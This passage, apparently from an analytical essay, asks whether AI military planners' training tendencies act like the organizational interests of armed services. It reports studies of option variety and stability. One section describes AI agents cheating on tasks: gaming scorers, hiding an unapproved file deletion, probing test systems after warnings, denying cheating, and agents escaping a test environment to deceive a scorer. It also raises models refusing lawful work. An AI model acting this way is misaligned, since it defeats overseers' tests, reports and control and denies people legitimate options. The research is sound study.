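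The third trial, in September 2025, involved broader problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that machines could write a course of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. It found that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human crews' options.

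This comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and the people worked under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, told Breaking Defense that the crews had one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of new documents (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could read them.

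The trial is still good evidence that a well-prepared machine can write usable tactical options quickly. One participant described some of them as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The tools may not all have been language models, either. The Air Force has kept developing the approach, and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a later trial that combined several AI tools.

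The published figures measure how many options the machines wrote, how fast they wrote them and how many would work, but not how much the options differed. Ohlund's example of a wide range of options was a bomber that could approach from several directions, each requiring different refuelling and support. Those choices matter to the crew, but they amount to one option for a president deciding whether to bomb at all.

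### Measuring variety

A simple count can make a narrow list look wide. Suppose one planner gives the president ten workable drafts, of which nine are bombing raids at different hours and one is an escort plan. Another gives her three drafts: bombing, escort and a night raid. One way to compare them is to work out each kind of option's share of the list and calculate:

effective number of options = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

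The first list scores 1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2, and the second scores 3. The score depends on which drafts someone counts as the same kind of option. It also ignores quality, so an officer would still have to remove the drafts that could not work.

Researchers have measured the variety of language models' answers mostly in everyday writing. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Asking another company's model may therefore add less variety than one would expect from human writers who had never met.

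It is unclear how far this applies to military options. A plan has to fit the available forces and the geography, while a metaphor about time can be almost anything, so good planners might also produce similar answers. But if most models first suggest bombing coastal guns, a staff could consult five of them without any proposing a raid.

The best comparison with people in a crisis comes from Solopova and colleagues. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students included. That small drop is little evidence that the models were more alike than people would be.

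In the first round, the models made the same choices as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. With three to six actions on each menu, random choices would match the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so agreement in the second round was close to chance. But only one group of students made the choices for each country, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

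In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested stronger models on open-ended work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Graded against Epoch's standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models that perform equally well on tests with set answers may therefore differ considerably on open-ended work.

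The habits Epoch found in non-military tasks would also matter in a military planner. A model that relies on its first attempt will tend to develop the first workable plan and stop looking, much as Allison thought human staffs did. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an AI planner that ranked a staff's drafts alongside its own could rank a good human option too low.

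None of the experiments described here compared the variety of options that models and human staffs write. Researchers could do this by giving several models and several staffs the same goal, forces and deadline, without a list of options to choose from. Officers who did not know who had written each draft could then remove the unworkable options and count how many different kinds were left. COA-GPT wrote its own plans, but its tests measured how well the plans performed, not how much they differed. Park and colleagues note that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited.

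## Whether training tendencies play the part of organizational interests

An air force's preference for bombers exists before any crisis begins. It stays much the same from one crisis to the next, and it affects which options the service's planners write. If an AI planner's training tendencies work the same way, a president who replaced her officers with software might only exchange one slanted list for another. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

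1. An organizational interest exists before the problem, is stable across problems and changes which options get written.
2. A training tendency also exists before the problem, is stable across problems and changes which options get written.
3. Training tendencies therefore play the part of organizational interests in the writing of options.

Others have made parts of this comparison. *Making Choices Rational* traces the decision models used in organization theory and in AI to a shared view of decision-making as calculation towards a goal. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, draw on Allison and Halperin to explain why a government has no single goal against which to score an AI adviser.

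Taejin Park (2026) comes closest to the full argument in *Behavioural feasible set*. He argues that companies that buy an AI model for advice also acquire value judgements from its developer's training, which they can neither see nor renegotiate. They can change their instructions to the model and the questions their employees ask it, but not the training. Park writes about business decisions, so applying his work to military options is an inference, not his claim.

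### Stability across problems

A model's tendencies normally form in training, before anyone describes a crisis to it, but showing that they are stable requires an experiment. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either keep producing while monitoring it or halt production. One option in each dilemma matched values that developers say they train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy. The other served a legitimate aim, such as profit, but partly compromised those values.

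Park asked each model for 50 answers to neutrally worded prompts, then for 50 more under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. He tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, along with two small commercial models. The last column below covers only dilemmas in which the model initially favoured the scrupulous option, each tried under all three pressures.

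| Model | Favoured the scrupulous option, neutral wording | Switched under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before assistant training | 10 of 20 dilemmas | 20 of 30 trials |
| Llama after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park also worked out how far a model has to move before it changes its usual recommendation. If p is the probability that it picks its favoured option under neutral wording, his measure simplifies to:

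distance = −½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

The distance is 0.02 when p is 0.6, 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. A strong tendency is therefore much harder to reverse than a moderate one. In the trained Llama, pressure reversed the tendency in two of the four dilemmas with a distance below 0.3, and in none of the nine with a distance above 1.

This is good evidence that training can create a stable tendency, but stability is not always a fault. Halting production may be the right answer however much the shareholders complain. The untrained Llama's initial preference was also weak, so there was little to reverse. In the ten dilemmas where it favoured the scrupulous option, it chose that option only 58 per cent of the time. An AI planner that kept proposing to bomb the coastal guns under every kind of pressure might be biased, or bombing might be the best plan.

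A tendency may also hold for one kind of problem and not another. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how much weight models gave to each fact in a case and compared this with the weights an organization had used in its past decisions. They scored the match from −1 for opposite weights to 1 for identical ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.84 on 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about fair trials, but −0.03 on old consumer credit decisions from Germany. An air force's interest in bombers probably varies less from one crisis to the next.

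A stable tendency also doesn't always produce the same option. Bendor and Hammond use the example of Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A player following this rule looks friendly against one opponent and hostile against another. An AI planner that tended to match the enemy's last use of force would write mild options in one crisis and severe ones in the next, so someone would have to vary the enemy's behaviour to find the tendency.

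The evidence that training changes which military options models write is weaker, because Park supplied both options, and most of the other military experiments also supplied theirs. Preference training does narrow the range of poems and stories that models write, and it would be surprising if it did not narrow plans at all. Park explains why this would matter by drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished the formal right to decide from real control over decisions. A system that proposes the options can gain some real control even if a manager still signs every decision.

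### Who benefits

The argument leaves out a fourth feature of organizational interests, which is that somebody benefits from them. An air force that wins a mission gets money for bombers and promotes officers who flew them, and some of those officers write the next set of options. This helps explain why the preference for bombing persists and why the people who hold it defend it. If a critic refutes one of their arguments, they have a reason to look for another.

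A language model has no budget, promotion or mission to protect, so it loses nothing if the president chooses the night raid. Its tendencies would persist even if they harmed everyone, because its weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

In this respect training tendencies are more like routines. Bendor and Hammond quote Herbert Simon's remark that much of the training of a football team, an army battalion or a fire company goes into "developing habitual responses". Developers do something similar when they adjust a model over many examples. Allison's Model II also suits an AI planner better than his Model III does. An analyst can trace a proposal to bomb back to an existing habit, but cannot easily say who bargained with whom when one planner writes the whole list.

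We cannot tell from a single list of options whether habit or interest produced it. Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for preference training in which an answer's reward is its true merit plus α log p, where p is how probable the answer was beforehand. We can represent an interest in bombers similarly, by adding a fixed bonus b to the merit of any bombing plan. This extension is only an illustration, since Zhang and colleagues were not writing about interests.

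Suppose a model gave bombing the guns a probability of 0.6 and a raid a probability of 0.1. Familiarity then favours bombing by α ln 6, or about 1.8α. If b is also 1.8α, a habit and an interest favour bombing equally, and nobody could distinguish them using this problem alone.

Now suppose that the enemy has taken hostages in a building. Most writing about such cases describes raids, so the raid has a probability of 0.6 and bombing 0.1. Familiarity now favours the raid by 1.8α, but an interest in bombers still favours bombing by b. A planner that proposes bombing in both cases, despite the hostages, is behaving more like someone with an interest in bombers, whereas one that proposes the familiar plan each time is following a habit.

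### Scores and promotion

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores, may still supply something like a reason to defend a result. NIST, the American standards agency, warns of reward hacking, in which models settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

If an air force promotes officers whose exercise plans destroy the most targets, its senior ranks will fill with people who write such plans. These officers may believe in their plans and never think about promotion. Training could similarly select for high-scoring plans without the model having any desire for a high score.

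The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

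In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The agent met its target but defeated the purpose of the task. An AI planner could do the same by leaving escorts out of a sortie total to make an attack look smaller. The Joint Staff's estimate of 52 sorties in October 1962 also left out escorts, though nobody has shown that the staff was trying to improve a score.

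Some models also keep looking for shortcuts after being told not to. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. We would also expect an official defending an interest to find a new method when the old one is blocked.

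Models may also conceal what they have done. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Faisal describes a more elaborate case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the closed system where they were taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

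These results make it harder to dismiss every training tendency as a passive habit, because some agents pursued a score by changing methods and cooperating. But the results don't show an interest in a particular weapon or mission. Gray Swan's tasks were ordinary ones, and an agent that deletes a file to free up space has no stake in which weapons are used. A score-seeking planner would also change its recommendations more easily than an officer who has spent twenty years in bombers. It will tend to bomb every gun position if the score counts positions destroyed, but it may propose escorts if the score counts merchant ships that get through safely.

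Whoever writes the score therefore largely decides what a score-seeking planner will favour. If an air force uses the scoring from its own exercises, the planner could promote the air force's mission more consistently than its officers do, because the officers also have their own beliefs about what is right.

The rates also vary too widely for score-seeking to be an unavoidable feature of language models. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, but even the top of that range is well below Opus 5's measured rate.

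### Developers and armed services

People may benefit from a model's tendencies even if the model does not. Drinkall records that the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. He adds that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already removed bans on military use from their policies. These companies gain when armed forces keep buying, and they have reason to avoid model answers that would embarrass them.

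Such caution could shorten a list of options. Park left Google's Gemini out of his main analysis because it refused to answer a substantial share of his business dilemmas, but he does not establish why it refused. If an AI planner refused to write a lawful option because its developer feared bad publicity, the company would benefit and the president would lose a choice. That motive would be very close to an organizational interest, although the organization would be outside the government.

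But many tendencies do not seem to benefit the developer. In Weller and Barkett's court cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.84 and its smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. If a commercial interest had produced these results, we would expect the two models to lean the same way.

Park also had Llama rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before assistant training, it put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. Training changed the model's priorities, but it is hard to see what Meta would gain from that change.

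A developer has a more obvious interest in keeping the contract. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments can become dependent on one supplier as they build shared data systems around its product, and that strict procurement rules keep out new competitors. A training tendency could then last for years because replacing the model would be expensive. People who stood to lose from a replacement would defend the model, even if none of them knew or cared that it rarely proposed raids.

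The armed services can also pass on their interests through the documents they supply. In a parallel case, Weller and Barkett found that lenders' past credit decisions had given an applicant's sex and personal status about as much weight as length of employment. A lender can have such records without ever having written a discriminatory policy. Similarly, an archive of old war plans may favour bombers even if it contains no argument for them. A model that learned from the archive could reproduce the air force's preference, and real officers would still benefit.

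An officer can also choose the model. Drinkall concludes from differences in civilian targeting between models that this choice affects legal and moral risk. It may also affect which missions are proposed. If an airman tried three AI planners and bought the one that proposed bombing most often, its plans would favor his service's interest even though he hadn't modified the software.

### Three teams and three copies

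Human staffs and AI planners differ most when a leader asks for second opinions. If three independent teams each have a 0.3 chance of finding the night raid, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.657. If three copies of a model share a blind spot, so that they always succeed or fail together, the president's chance of seeing the raid stays at 0.3 even with three reports.

Real copies will usually fall between these extremes, as human teams with the same training do, because a model's answers vary. Pozniak and Sania extend the worry about shared blind spots to whole governments, warning that ministries and allies could fail in the same way if they share suppliers and model families. Two allies that used the same model might check each other's plans and overlook the same gaps. Secrecy makes it hard to find out how many governments depend on the same few systems.

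Rival services can do better than three neutral teams. Suppose that the marines would gain from a raid and have a 0.8 chance of proposing one, while the air force and navy each have a chance of 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but if the services work independently, the chance that at least one proposes the raid is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.82

These numbers are invented, but they show that conflicting interests can lengthen a list as well as shorten it. Park cites the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argue that advocates produce selective information but that competition between them limits this. Copies of one model don't compete unless somebody gives them different instructions. The benefit also disappears if the services have to agree on a single list, since the air force could then block the marines' proposal.

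A president can also allow for an interest that she knows about. When a marine recommends a marine operation, she can ask an airman what is wrong with it. She may not know that an AI planner tends to leave out raids, and it has no title or uniform that would alert her. Park similarly argues that managers cannot tell whether they are exercising their own judgement or inheriting someone else's unless they test the model.

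### Cheap drafts and quick instructions

AI planners have an advantage in a crisis because they can write 100 draft plans, which no human staff could do. If a model proposes a raid in 2 per cent of independent drafts, 100 drafts have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if officers need 20 minutes to check each draft, checking all 100 will take them more than 33 hours, so most of the time goes into reading plans rather than writing them. Extra drafts also won't produce a raid if the model's chance of proposing one is zero.

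Instructions can change a model much faster than orders change an armed service. When Weller and Barkett told models which facts the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators in its past decisions, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from −0.21 to 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to 0.63. By contrast, two years after Nixon had ordered smaller options, American planners were still producing mainly plans for large nuclear attacks.

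The results for credit decisions were less encouraging. The same kind of guidance moved all five models towards the lenders' past policy, but none scored above 0.21. Weller and Barkett attribute this partly to the models' resistance to changing how they weighed legally protected characteristics. That resistance may be desirable, since the old decisions may have been discriminatory. Even so, an organization cannot assume that a model will adopt its policy just because the policy is written down.

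Feedback can also make a model overcorrect. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it had approved fewer applicants than the lenders did, its approval rate rose from 37.5 to 99.5 per cent, far above the lenders' 70 per cent. An AI planner told that it proposed too few narrow strikes might similarly start proposing little else.

Another drawback of speed is that a developer can update a model and change its tendencies without the staff noticing. Pozniak and Sania therefore recommend testing over time rather than relying on one good result. An air force's leanings are harder to correct, but a president who learned about them last year can usually assume they remain.

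### Tests on a planning task

Researchers could separate these causes with a task like the one Kennedy faced in 1962. Suppose a president discovers a rival's missiles on a nearby island and wants them removed with as little risk of a wider war as possible. The AI planner receives photographs, a list of forces and several old plans, all of which include attacks on airfields, and it proposes only wide strikes. Researchers should invent the countries and change the details, because a model may otherwise repeat what it has read about Cuba.

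In the table, "routine" means a habit from the old plans or from training, and "interest" means a bias that benefits a service, a developer or a score. "Inability" means the planner lacks the skill to design a workable narrow strike or the forces cannot carry one out. The entries are predictions based on the accounts of Allison, Halperin and Park, not experimental results.

| Test | If the cause is routine | If the cause is interest | If the cause is inability |
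|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old plans from the documents | Narrow strikes become more common, unless the habit comes from training | The planner still adds airfields and finds new reasons for them | No workable narrow strike appears |
| Change the model but keep the documents | Little changes if the habit comes from the old plans | The list changes with the developer or the scoring used in training | A more capable model succeeds, unless the forces cannot carry out the strike |
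| Name the service that the planner works for | The targets stay much the same | The options favour that service's forces, even when the facts do not | No workable narrow strike appears |
| Request a strike on the missiles alone | A workable plan appears at once | A plan appears, but with extra targets or an inflated force | The plan fails when officers check it |
| Draw more drafts | A few workable narrow strikes appear | Narrow strikes remain absent or appear only in a weak form | Narrow strikes may appear, but none would work |

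Researchers would need many drafts for each test, because a model's answers vary by chance. If narrow strikes made up 5 per cent of drafts with the old plans and 20 per cent without them, about 75 drafts of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Some results would still be ambiguous. A planner told that it works for the air force may propose more bombing because it is imitating air force writing, which reflects the service's interest. There may also be good reasons to propose a larger force when asked for a narrow strike. In 1962 General Sweeney added about 100 sorties against the defences around the missiles, and pilots might have died without those sorties.

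The planner may also have a sound military objection to the narrow strike. Kennedy's officers said that aircraft left on the island could attack the United States. Researchers could test whether this concern explains the planner's choice by giving it the same task with no aircraft on the island. If it still proposed bombing the empty airfields as a defence against air attack, the aircraft were probably not the reason it had included the airfields before.
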